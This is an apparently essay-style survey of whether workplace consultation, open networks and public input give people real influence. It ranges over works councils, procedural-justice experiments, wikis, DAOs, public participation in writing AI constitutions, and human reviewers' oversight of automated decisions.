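German workers can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees, and about 40 percent of them have one. Unlike workers with a minority of seats, the council must agree before management can act on some subjects, including working hours, leave schedules and technology that can monitor employees. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

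If the delivery firm were in Germany and wanted software that records how long each driver stops, the council could refuse. The firm would then have to do without the software until the council agreed or the committee ruled. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the fallback is the existing arrangement, which the drivers already know they can accept. Management therefore has a reason to offer something better, perhaps by deleting the records every week. On the board of a medium-sized firm, by contrast, the fallback is the plan itself, because the shareholders pass it even if the workers vote no.

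The legal power of councils to delay a decision is clearer than the average effect of these rights, which is hard to measure because councils exist only where workers choose to elect them. Workers may do so when management is already planning layoffs, or when they are already well organized. A simple comparison of workplaces with and without councils would mix the effects of these conditions with the effect of the council.

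German law also addresses the gap in knowledge that Mulder and Wilke studied. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess the use of AI has been able to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one. The expert can ask what the software measures and what it leaves out, as the Norwegian union's data stewards tried to do. The council still has to agree with the employer on whom to hire and at what price.

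A works council's right to refuse a technology can depend on whether the employer can use it to monitor employees. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the company wasn't monitoring employees, because it couldn't see what they did in those accounts. A company that built the same tool into its own systems and could read the records would probably need its works council's agreement.

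### Where influence shows up

Workers most clearly affected decisions about their own tasks and hours. They knew more about these subjects than their managers did, and managers could usually give way without losing much. To influence the firm's direction, workers needed someone on the other side to support them, or an interest they shared with management, as in the Yugoslav pay rises. The most important exception, the protection of skilled jobs in German firms where workers held half the board seats, rests on some of the weakest evidence.

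Formal rights seem to give workers more influence over management's decisions, though less than the rules provide for. *Industrial Democracy in Europe* (1981), which reports a survey of about 9,000 employees in twelve countries, found that workers and their representatives generally had more influence where rules gave them a larger part in decisions. Individual workers still reported little influence over major decisions nearly everywhere. Countries that give workers strong rights also tend to have strong unions, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

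Finnish firms and workers negotiate how workers will be represented, and many agree to share information without giving workers any real power to decide. Jäger and Schoefer think this could explain why productivity rose, since managers learn what workers know. Management may then make different decisions because of what workers tell it, so workers pass Dahl's test, but it acts on the information only when doing so serves its own goals. For example, management will probably improve a driver's route if the driver reports that two stops are impossible to reach before noon, but it may not shorten shifts if the driver reports that everybody's shift is too long.

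A works council's power when it disagrees with management can differ even within a single decision. If the delivery firm's plan to replace drivers with self-driving vans would put many of them out of work, German law would require the firm to negotiate with the council over whether and how to carry out the plan, but the firm could go ahead without the council's consent. If the two sides couldn't agree on compensation for the drivers, however, the arbitration committee could impose a settlement. So although the drivers could not vote to keep the vans out, the council could make them more expensive, and management might then buy fewer.

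## Whether being consulted produces consent without influence

Consulting the drivers could benefit the delivery firm even if it buys exactly as many self-driving vans as it had planned, because drivers who have had a say may accept the vans more readily. The legitimation view relies on this effect. To isolate it, an experiment has to give some people a say and others none, keep the decision the same for both, and compare how the two groups feel about it. Several well-known experiments come close, but in most of them the participants had at least a little influence.

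### Speaking before and after a decision

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of having influence. They gave 179 students a scheduling task and a goal for how much of it to complete. One group could comment before the experimenter set the goal, a second only after it was final, and a third not at all. All three groups were given the same goal.

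Students who spoke before the goal was set rated their treatment as the fairest. Those who spoke afterward could not change the goal, but they still rated their treatment as fairer than students who had no say did. Speaking beforehand also made students feel they had more control.

Suppose the average fairness ratings had been 3 out of 7 with no say, 4 with a say after the decision and 5 with a say before it. The first added point would come from being heard, and the second from influence the students thought they might have. A manager who has already signed the contract for the vans could earn both points by hiding that and asking drivers whether to buy them, but only the first by admitting it and asking for comments anyway.

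A common explanation is that people take being heard as a sign of respect. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two studies in which people appraised their own written assignments after researchers promised them different amounts of influence over the evaluation. Those who felt the evaluator appreciated their views tended to find the evaluation fairer. This is only a correlation, and people who liked their evaluation may have assumed that the evaluator had listened.

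A fair procedure tends to improve people's opinion of an authority more than their satisfaction with the outcome. Drivers could leave a meeting thinking better of management and still hate the vans. The drivers also risked losing their jobs, whereas the students had little to lose from a goal they disliked.

### Votes in Indonesian villages

The stakes were higher in rural Indonesia, where villages competed for government money to build roads, water systems and other public works. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) compared two ways for a village to choose what to propose. Of 49 villages, a random selection held a vote open to all adults, and the rest held the usual meeting, attended mostly by village officials and hamlet representatives. Each village chose one general project and one women's project, chosen only by women.

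| | Villages with meetings | Villages with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people taking part | 48 | 807 |
| General projects that were roads or bridges | 61% | 59% |
| General projects for irrigation | 19% | 24% |
| General projects for water or sanitation | 13% | 12% |
| Residents who planned to contribute labor | 70% | 84% |

The two procedures led to almost the same kinds of general project, but people liked the results of the votes much better. The share who thought the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the villages that voted. Most of this difference remained when Olken controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the person's own hamlet and whether it was their favorite.

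Only women could vote on the women's projects, although men would also use a new well, and satisfaction rose only among women. The individual increases were of borderline statistical significance, but they are consistent with people responding to the vote itself.

This is good evidence that voting makes people more satisfied with much the same result, but it doesn't show that they were satisfied without having influence. The winning project became the village's official proposal, so if the villagers had voted for a school, the village would have proposed one. By Dahl's test they had power as a group, and they used it to choose roughly what the meetings chose in other villages.

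The votes also moved general projects toward central and less populous hamlets, and women's projects toward poorer ones. But the types of women's projects chosen were closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken attributes this to a form of agenda control. The ballot listed projects that each hamlet had nominated at earlier meetings, and leaders seem to have dominated those meetings more in the poorer hamlets. Poor women could now bring a project to their own hamlet, but it might be a road when they would have preferred a well.

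Bargaining could explain some of the satisfaction. One village head had planned to steer the general project to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed for reelection. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded Hamlet Four to back the project by promising to lobby for a road there later. The project stayed the same, but Hamlet Four got a promise it might not have gotten otherwise. Olken found no sign that such deals were common, although residents of the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that somebody had lobbied them.

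The survey also took place before anyone knew which proposals would get money. Only 12 of the 49 general projects did, so satisfaction may have faded later in the other villages. The effect was strongest in poor villages and close to zero in the richest ones, so it may not carry over to a workplace where people are used to having a say.

### A small change to a forecast

People also accept an algorithm more readily if they can change its results a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well American high school students had done on a standardized math test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

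In the first experiment, some participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts of students' percentile ranks or none. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A third group could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could change its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result.

A second experiment varied how much people could change the model's forecasts, and this had little effect on how many chose to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily greater control. In a third experiment, people who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. Limiting how much they could change the forecasts made little difference to their satisfaction.

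If drivers accept an AI's routes once they can move each stop by ten minutes, their employer might cut that to five minutes, then two, and stop cutting just before the drivers start to complain. The drivers would still have some power over their routes, but the employer would have chosen the smallest amount that kept them content.

The participants in these experiments benefited from accepting the model because it predicted better than they did. The same small right could lead people to accept a system that performs worse than they do, or one that serves somebody else's interests. Drivers might agree to a route that saves the firm fuel but gets them home an hour later.

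In the fall of 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested the same statistical model on 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The students could get advice from the model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. In their Oxford Law Blogs summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers report that students chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged. Letting students adjust the advice raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions.

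The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate overall. Students were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did adjust it, they changed it by less. Letting students adjust the advice therefore increased their use of the model without guarding against its large errors. The increase was modest, though, because most students already preferred the model, and people who now use AI every day may need even less persuading.

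### Rules the workers wrote themselves

People can also have considerable influence and use it in ways that strengthen management's control. In *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), the organizational researcher James Barker describes a small American maker of circuit boards that he calls ISE Communications. In 1988 the company replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. Senior managers had written a vision statement, and the teams worked out what it meant for their daily work. Members agreed, for example, that everyone should arrive on time and stay late if an order had to go out.

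At first these were informal understandings that the workers had reached together. As new workers joined, the teams turned the understandings into rules and enforced them. One team warned workers who arrived late that they would be gone after the third time if they did nothing to improve. A worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat with his neighbor when the boss was away, but now the whole team was around him, watching what he did.

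Barker calls this "concertive control", meaning that workers act in concert to control one another. He argues that it was stricter than the supervisors' control and harder to resist, because workers could no longer complain about an unreasonable boss and had to object to their colleagues and to rules the team had made.

The teams clearly pass Dahl's test, since different judgments would have produced different rules. In Pateman's terms, they came close to full participation in everyday decisions. But managers had set the rules' purpose, and workers who spent their meetings discussing how to ship an order on time had less reason to ask whether the deadline was sensible. If the delivery firm's AI gave each depot a parcel target and let the drivers decide how to meet it, the drivers might likewise press a slow colleague harder than a manager would, without debating the target.

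The workers may have had good reasons of their own for being strict. Team members have to do a late colleague's work, so they may care more about punctuality than a supervisor does. Barker studied only one company, so his account can't establish how often self-management has this result. The Chilean workers who took over decisions about wages and work rules also used their influence to reduce differences in pay, which did not suit the old management.

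### Meetings that made workers less deferential

*Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (Wu and Paluck, 2020) reports two field experiments that support Pateman's prediction that people who take part in decisions at work become less willing to defer to authority elsewhere. If consultation mainly taught people to accept authority, workers who got more of it should have become more deferential.

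The first took place at a textile factory in China with 65 sewing groups and 1,752 workers, most of them women. Every morning, supervisors lectured their groups for 20 minutes and set each worker a production goal. Once a week for six weeks, randomly selected groups instead held a meeting where the supervisor kept quiet and a research assistant invited the workers to discuss problems and ideas. Each worker then announced her own goal. In the other groups, a research assistant silently watched the usual lecture. Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers answered questions on a six-point scale.

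| Average answer, from 1 to 6 | Usual meetings | Participatory meetings |
|---|---|---|
| People should obey and respect authority | 4.23 | 3.87 |
| The world is just, and people get what they deserve | 4.10 | 3.86 |
| Managers and workers are in conflict in Chinese society | 3.29 | 3.55 |
| I take an interest in politics | 3.80 | 4.06 |

The changes were small on the scale, but only two hours of meetings, spread over six weeks, still affected such general attitudes a month later. The workers perceived no more conflict between rich and ordinary people than before, so they had not simply become more negative about everything.

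Workers from the participatory meetings were also more likely to report that the factory's managers cared about and respected them. They produced more, too. In an interview with Méndez Beck in *Q&A with Members*, Wu put the increase in output at 10.6 percent and said that it lasted for nine weeks after the meetings ended. The legitimation view is therefore right about these workers' attitudes to the management that arranged the meetings, but not about their attitudes to authority in general.

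What the workers said probably did not change management's decisions. The researchers noticed no new information about the work in the discussions, and the sewing tasks left little room for any. But these workers set their own goals, while supervisors set them for everyone else. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from speaking and how much from this small power to decide.

Wu and Paluck repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff in 32 departments at Princeton University, where the managers led the meetings themselves. The staff also became less deferential and less convinced that the world is just, though the smaller sample makes these results less certain. Their opinion of the university did not improve, probably because it was already high.

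Princeton's administrators told Méndez Beck that the university did not require managers to adopt the new meetings, but that all of them now knew they had "an effective tool at their disposal". The staff gained no right to the meetings, so their continued chance to speak depends on whether their manager finds them useful.

### When people see that nobody is listening

Consultation can also make people angrier than a plain order would. The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found in the late 1970s that people who could comment on how someone divided a payment usually accepted an unfair division more readily. But this could reverse when they learned that another participant also thought the division unfair. People who had spoken up in vain could then be more dissatisfied than people who had never had the chance, which researchers call the frustration effect.

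The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel surveyed employees of a Dutch healthcare organization. Employees who believed that managers asked for their opinions without intending to consider them spoke up less, and their groups had more conflict. The survey can't establish whether the distrust or the conflict came first, since employees in a quarrelsome group may also trust their managers less. But the pattern fits New Haven, where years of empty meetings led residents to demand control of the program and win it.

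These results suggest that consultation without influence works best for management when people can't tell that they have no influence, or can't compare their views with each other. Folger's participants turned against the procedure when they learned that somebody else agreed with them. Drivers who fill in a paper form in the break room will soon find out that everyone asked for shorter routes and nobody got them. An AI that interviews each of the 200 drivers separately through an app could leave each one thinking that the others were satisfied. Management would lose this advantage if a union asked its members the same questions, or if the firm published all the answers.

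### When acceptance is deserved

A hearing can be worth having even if it changes nothing. A judge who lets a defendant speak before passing a mandatory sentence treats the defendant as someone the court owes an explanation. Most people would think less of a court that skipped this step to save time. People who accept a decision more readily because someone listened to them and explained it honestly may fully understand their situation.

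The difficulty comes when people accept a decision because they wrongly think they had influence over it. One way to check for this is to ask whether they would still accept the decision if they knew exactly what their part in it could change. The students who commented on a final goal knew that it was final and still felt better treated than those who had no say. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also knew how limited their influence was, because they had to type out a sentence describing how far they could change the model's forecasts. The students who spoke before the goal was set may have been mistaken about their influence, since they felt they had more control but got the same goal as everyone else.

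Indonesian voters knew they were choosing between the projects on the ballot, but they may not have known how far village leaders had shaped the list. An honest description of the vote would therefore have to include who chose the options. Similarly, the delivery firm could truthfully tell its panel that the vote is binding without mentioning that management had already removed the options it disliked.

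Even an honest hearing could weaken people's position if it makes them less inclined to seek power of their own. A driver who feels respected may see less need to pay into a strike fund. Wu and Paluck's results are mixed. The factory workers became more interested in politics and more aware of conflict between workers and managers, but they also came to like their own management more. The experiments did not test whether the workers became more or less willing to oppose management.

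Being heard by an AI may also be a weaker sign of respect than being heard by a person. A supervisor who listens to 20 minutes of complaints gives up time and may have to face the people whose requests she turns down. A program can thank 200 drivers by name every morning at almost no cost to the firm, whether or not anyone who can change the routes reads what they wrote. If drivers value being heard because they take it as a sign of respect, the firm would need to tell them who reads their comments, what that person can change, and what changes have resulted so far.

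## Whether open networks and public consultation move control away from the center

Even if the delivery firm consults its drivers honestly, someone at head office decides what to do with their answers. An open network has no head office. Anyone can connect a computer to the internet, edit a wiki or buy votes in an organization run through a blockchain. But a few people may still control something everyone else needs, such as the network's names, its rules or most of its votes.

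### Rules that everyone has to share

In *Protocol* (2004), the media theorist Alexander Galloway argues that the internet is highly controlled even though nobody directs it from one place. The control lies in its protocols, the technical rules that computers must follow to connect. Galloway compares them to the rules of the road, which let drivers take any route but require them all to stop at red lights.

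Data exchange on the internet is decentralized. In the early 1960s, the engineer Paul Baran designed a network without a central hub so that it could survive a nuclear attack. It broke each message into small packets, which traveled separately and were reassembled at their destination. The internet works similarly, and its main protocols, TCP/IP, let any computer contact any other on equal terms.

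The naming system is a hierarchy. People type names such as www.rhizome.org, but computers need numbers such as 206.252.131.211. The Domain Name System finds the number by reading the name from right to left:

1. A root server, at the top of the hierarchy, directs the request to the machine responsible for names ending in "org".
2. That machine directs it to the one responsible for "rhizome".
3. The last machine supplies the number for "www".

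Each level depends on the one above it. If somebody deleted "org" from the root, every name ending in "org" would stop working. Galloway goes too far when he writes that whoever controls the root could make China vanish from the internet within a day. Chinese computers would keep their numbers, and Chinese engineers could set up their own name servers. But most people abroad would lose access to Chinese sites until somebody found a workaround.

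The managers of the root have been reluctant to use this power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused. By Dahl's test, ICANN's managers still had a great deal of power over Russian sites, because agreeing would have cut many people off from those sites.

The shared standards bind everyone, including the people at the top. Two computers can communicate only if they follow the same rules, so the only way to reject TCP/IP is to disconnect. Engineers write most of these standards in an open organization and publish them for free, but few other people have the skill or time to take part.

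P2P Foundation's *Protological Control* replies that Galloway mistakes a shared rule for control by a ruler. TCP/IP gives every computer the same opportunity to communicate, which takes power away from the governments and companies that used to monopolize it. This is a good objection to calling TCP/IP top-down control, but it doesn't apply to the naming system, where some people can switch others off. Even a rule that treats everyone equally can favor some aims over others. If the delivery firm's five depots traded parcels through an open standard with a field for the deadline but none for the driver's hours, they would put deadlines first without a head office telling them to.

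### Groups without official leaders

A group can develop a center of control without any technology. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, many groups in the American women's liberation movement refused to have leaders or formal rules because they associated both with domination. Jo Freeman, an activist in the movement, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) that this hid power without removing it.

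Her explanation begins with group members who are friends and also talk outside meetings. They listen to each other more closely, interrupt each other less and often agree on a decision beforehand. Nobody needs to plan this. The other members may not know how the group makes its decisions, and since they never gave the friends any power, they have no procedure for taking it away.

Admission to the inner circle had little to do with ability. In many cities, it helped to be married to a man in the New Left, because these men had mailing lists and printing presses that the movement needed. Women with full-time jobs didn't have time to go to every meeting and make the right friends. The movement also refused to choose spokeswomen, so journalists chose them, and the movement could not dismiss them.

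Freeman recommended formal rules that everyone could see. She wanted members to choose people for specific tasks, hold them responsible, rotate the tasks, and share information and equipment. She didn't expect this to abolish informal elites, but thought it would give other members a way to challenge them. She also accepted that groups without formal rules were good for discussion and could manage a small, narrow task if about five people worked closely together. According to the introduction to a 1984 reprint of *The tyranny of structurelessness*, Cathy Levine, another writer on the movement, feared that Freeman's rules would bring back the stifling bureaucracy of older organizations.

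Freeman wrote from experience and did not count how many groups developed an elite. Online communities keep much better records. Wikis record every edit, so researchers can see who made the rules and who undid other people's work.

### Early leaders on 683 wikis

The German sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that democratic organizations come under the control of a small group of leaders as they grow. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested it in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). They started with 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia, on subjects such as video games and television shows, and selected the 1 percent with the most contributors. After they dropped wikis with damaged records, 683 remained, with more than 33 million edits in total.

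Some wiki contributors are administrators, who can delete pages and block other users. Adding administrators takes no resources, so this power can be shared with any number of contributors. Shaw and Hill examined what happened each week as the number of contributors grew, controlling for factors such as the wiki's age and activity.

| What Shaw and Hill measured | What happened as a wiki gained contributors |
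|---|---|
| Appointment of new administrators | It became less likely |
| Edits to pages about rules and policy | Administrators made more of them, and other users did not |
| Edits by experienced users that administrators undid | The number rose |

The first result is the clearest. Based on their figures, a wiki with twice as many contributors had about 14 percent lower odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week. A wiki about Seattle gained contributors steadily until 2010 but appointed no administrators after late 2005. For a typical wiki, the other two effects amounted to only a fraction of an edit per week.

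The third measure is also hard to interpret. To avoid counting the removal of spam, Shaw and Hill included only edits by people with at least five accepted contributions and few rejected ones. An administrator who undoes such an edit clearly disagrees with its author but may be right, since even a fan who has written fifty good pages about a television show can get an episode's name wrong.

The evidence from Wikipedia is more mixed. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how the site's policy on verifiable information developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2015) found that norms from the early years remained central for fifteen years, which would give the first editors lasting influence even if they no longer held any office.

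The Croatian Wikipedia shows how badly informal control can turn out. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with the Serbian Wikipedia, which faced similar threats but largely escaped capture. One reason, which fits Freeman's argument, is that the Croatian editors relied more on personal ties and less on formal rules. The group lost control only after editors from outside the Croatian Wikipedia intervened.

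### Who holds the votes in blockchain organizations

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, writes its formal rules into programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. Its members vote on changes and spending. Votes usually come from tokens that anyone can buy, so a person with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes. Holders can also delegate their votes.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) and *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) report measurements of many of the larger organizations.

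| | Pahari and colleagues | Madhwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 48 with large treasuries | 54 listed on Tally, a voting service |
| Date of the data | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Concentration | In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power | In the median organization, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest had 98% |
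| Participation | Where holders had to register to vote, an average of 21% of eligible tokens were registered | In the median organization, 4.3% of all tokens voted |

Many of these organizations have a quorum, a minimum number of votes needed for a valid decision. In 24 of the 38 organizations where Madhwal and colleagues could check, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet it. That delegate could still be outvoted, but when few people vote, a majority may need few votes beyond the delegate's own. In 11 other organizations, the quorum was larger than the total of all delegated votes, so delegates could not make a valid decision on their own even if all of them voted.

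These figures count blockchain addresses, not people. One person can have several addresses, which would make power more concentrated than it looks. An address can also belong to an exchange that holds tokens for thousands of customers. Large delegates don't necessarily act together or against the wishes of the people who chose them.

Some of the concentration comes from rules that protect the organization. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attackers bought many tokens, voted immediately and stole the treasury. To prevent this, some organizations give votes only to people who lock up their tokens for a time, and none of those in the sample had suffered such an attack. At Curve, a trading service, holders have to lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many instead give their tokens to an intermediary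 called Convex, which locks them up, passes on most of the profits and gives the holders a substitute token they can sell at any time. Convex keeps the votes and now has 53 percent of the voting power at Curve.

Power over a vote can also come from deciding when to hold it. In December 2025 Ernesto Boado, an engineer who had worked on the lending service Aave, proposed that its token holders take control of the Aave brand. The proposal, as published by the vote-tracking site Goverland, covered the name and associated assets, whoever held them. Aave Labs, the company run by the service's founder, held some of them. On December 21 it put the proposal to a vote without consulting Boado, according to DL News. The founder said that people had discussed it enough, while critics accused the company of rushing the vote through over Christmas. ForkLog reports that 55.29 percent voted against, 41.21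 percent abstained and 3.5 percent voted in favor. The proposal might also have failed in January, but Boado did not get to choose when the vote took place.

### When people can copy the system and leave

Defenders of open networks reply that concentrated power matters less if people can leave and take a copy of the system with them. Anyone may copy open-source software or a freely licensed encyclopedia and start a rival version, known as a fork. This gives leaders a reason to keep people satisfied. In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the right to copy gives people a better fallback if they refuse what the leaders propose.

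The threat to leave and copy the project has worked at least once on Wikipedia. In February 2002 most of the active Spanish-language contributors left after hearing that the site might carry advertising, and they copied its articles to a new encyclopedia hosted by the University of Seville. Wikipedia never carried advertisements. A leader of the split later claimed much of the credit, although many of those who stayed also disliked the idea of advertising. The Spanish Wikipedia recovered and overtook the new site within a few years. The contributors may therefore have achieved more by changing Wikipedia through their departure than by creating the copy.

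People who fork a network can also exclude the person they want to escape. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network run on a blockchain. Several exchanges then used their customers' tokens to help Sun replace the people who ran the network. Within weeks, his opponents copied Steem's software and records to a new network called Hive, leaving out Sun's tokens.

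But on the 683 wikis that Shaw and Hill studied, administrators kept their positions even though anyone could copy all the text. Leaving is difficult partly because enough people have to leave together. Suppose the delivery firm's routing software is free to copy, but a drivers' cooperative would need 60 drivers to cover its costs. If each driver expects only 20 others to join, all 200 drivers stay, even if all of them would prefer the cooperative.

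The drivers would also need things they can't copy, such as the firm's vans and the name its customers know. The Aave dispute was about similar assets, because people who copied Aave's code would not get its name or web address. The threat to leave becomes much more credible if an outsider supplies what is missing. If a supermarket promised the cooperative its parcels, management might make concessions before any driver left.

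It is even harder to leave with a copy of the most capable AI models. A few developers publish the internal numbers that make up a model, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it and retrain it. Only Anthropic can do this with Claude, and only OpenAI with its own leading models. A dissatisfied user can switch to another company's model, but that company will also have written the rules for its model.

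### Asking the public what an AI should value

Both companies have invited the public to help write those rules. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, and in August 2025 the company published the results of a project called collective alignment.

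| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 adults in the United States | More than 1,000 people around the world |
| What they did | Proposed principles and voted on them | Ranked AI answers to contested questions and gave their reasons |
| How this became rules | Researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution | OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec and drafted changes where they differed |
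| What changed | The rules of an experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Some passages of the Model Spec |
| Who could reject the result | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic's participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. They removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, combined similar ones, and reworded the remaining statements for use in training.

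About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced information and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias.

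The participants had considerable power over the experimental model, because different votes would have changed its training. They had much less power over the Claude that people use. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic chose the principle itself and was not required to adopt any.

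The method also favored agreement. For example, the public's constitution did not include the statement that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, because the groups disagreed about it. Leaving out such statements is a reasonable way to find rules that most people can accept. But an AI still has to do something when the common good and individual rights conflict, and if the public's rules don't cover the case, the developer's other choices will determine what it does.

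OpenAI's participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, the company adopted some changes and declined others. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. That decision may have been wise, but the public's answers took effect only where OpenAI agreed with them. Pateman would call this partial participation. By contrast, the jury's verdict in Buterin's proposal is binding.

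Small groups of staff still write the main documents. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the primary author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Several colleagues wrote or revised parts of it, and the company asked outside experts and its own Claude models for comments. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI asks its models to serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that it sets.

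It makes sense to have few authors, because Anthropic's new constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and a thousand people voting on separate sentences would be unlikely to produce a consistent explanation. Others could still have the power to reject what a small group writes, as a parliament can reject a bill drafted by a committee, but neither company has given the public that power.

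### Decoration, or many authorities

Critics see such exercises as merely decorative. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that companies can use participation for their own ends, and that most initiatives leave out the question of whether AI should be used at all in a particular field, such as child protection. Anthropic's participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. Both projects count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

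The criticism is strongest when a company presents consultation as democratic control. The projects had some value as research. Anthropic learned that people wanted more attention to disability than its staff had given it, and it changed Claude's rules slightly as a result. To give the public more than an advisory role, a company would have to announce beforehand which parts of the rules people could change, how much support a change needed and who could overrule it.

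Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* doubts that handing power to "the community" would solve the problem. It is often unclear who belongs to the community. Those who attend participatory sessions tend to be activists, academics and professional facilitators, and a well-organized minority can take over. Small community-owned AI projects would also need computers, common standards and someone to settle disputes, any of which could create a new center of control.

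The essay recommends many separate authorities within a few firm common rules. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, local farmers' associations divide the water in each canal. Disputes between them go to a tribunal in Valencia that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries. The tribunal supports local management without replacing it.

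In AI, a medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's purchasing office could decline to buy it. None of them could rewrite the model's constitution, but the developer couldn't dismiss any of them and would have to satisfy them all to sell to hospitals. The Cosmos Institute accepts that this would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies. The state would still have to deal with dangers that no profession can handle alone, such as the theft of a model.

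Professional bodies also have their own interests. Doctors might reject a good diagnostic tool because it threatens their income. A random sample of the public is less likely to have such a bias, which is an advantage of how Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their participants.

But a sample of strangers disbands when the survey ends. If a developer promises to change its model and then doesn't, a licensing body can notice and withdraw its approval the following year, whereas the people who voted on Polis would have to find one another before they could act together.

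## Whether people who review AI output catch and stop its errors

Management at the delivery firm pays supervisors to review each route change the AI proposes, and any supervisor can refuse a change alone. They can limit the AI's mistakes only if they notice them and act on them. Researchers have tested whether people in similar jobs do both.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that a person oversees an AI effectively if and only if four conditions hold. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes these conditions.

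| Condition | What the overseer needs | At the delivery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to intervene | A refusal keeps the van off the route |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognize a problem and deal with it | The supervisor can find out whether the hill is icy |
| Self-control | To be in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk | The supervisor is still alert at the end of the shift |
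| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | The supervisor's bonus doesn't depend on quick approvals |

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes cases in which a condition for effective oversight was missing. In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that got different amounts of help. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides. As a result, advisers had much less causal power in practice than the rules gave them.

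In Australia's Robodebt system, the missing condition was fitting intentions among the reviewers. The system compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many passed notices on without checking them properly.

Reviewers may also side with their employer even when nobody has set them a target. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research center with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first.

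An employer that wants good oversight can fix much of this by changing its targets and telling managers to accept overrides. A lack of knowledge or attention is harder to fix, because reviewers often don't realize they are missing anything.

### What reviewers know that the software doesn't

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. But operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill to do it and lose track of what the plant is doing, so they are poorly prepared to take over. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible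 task".

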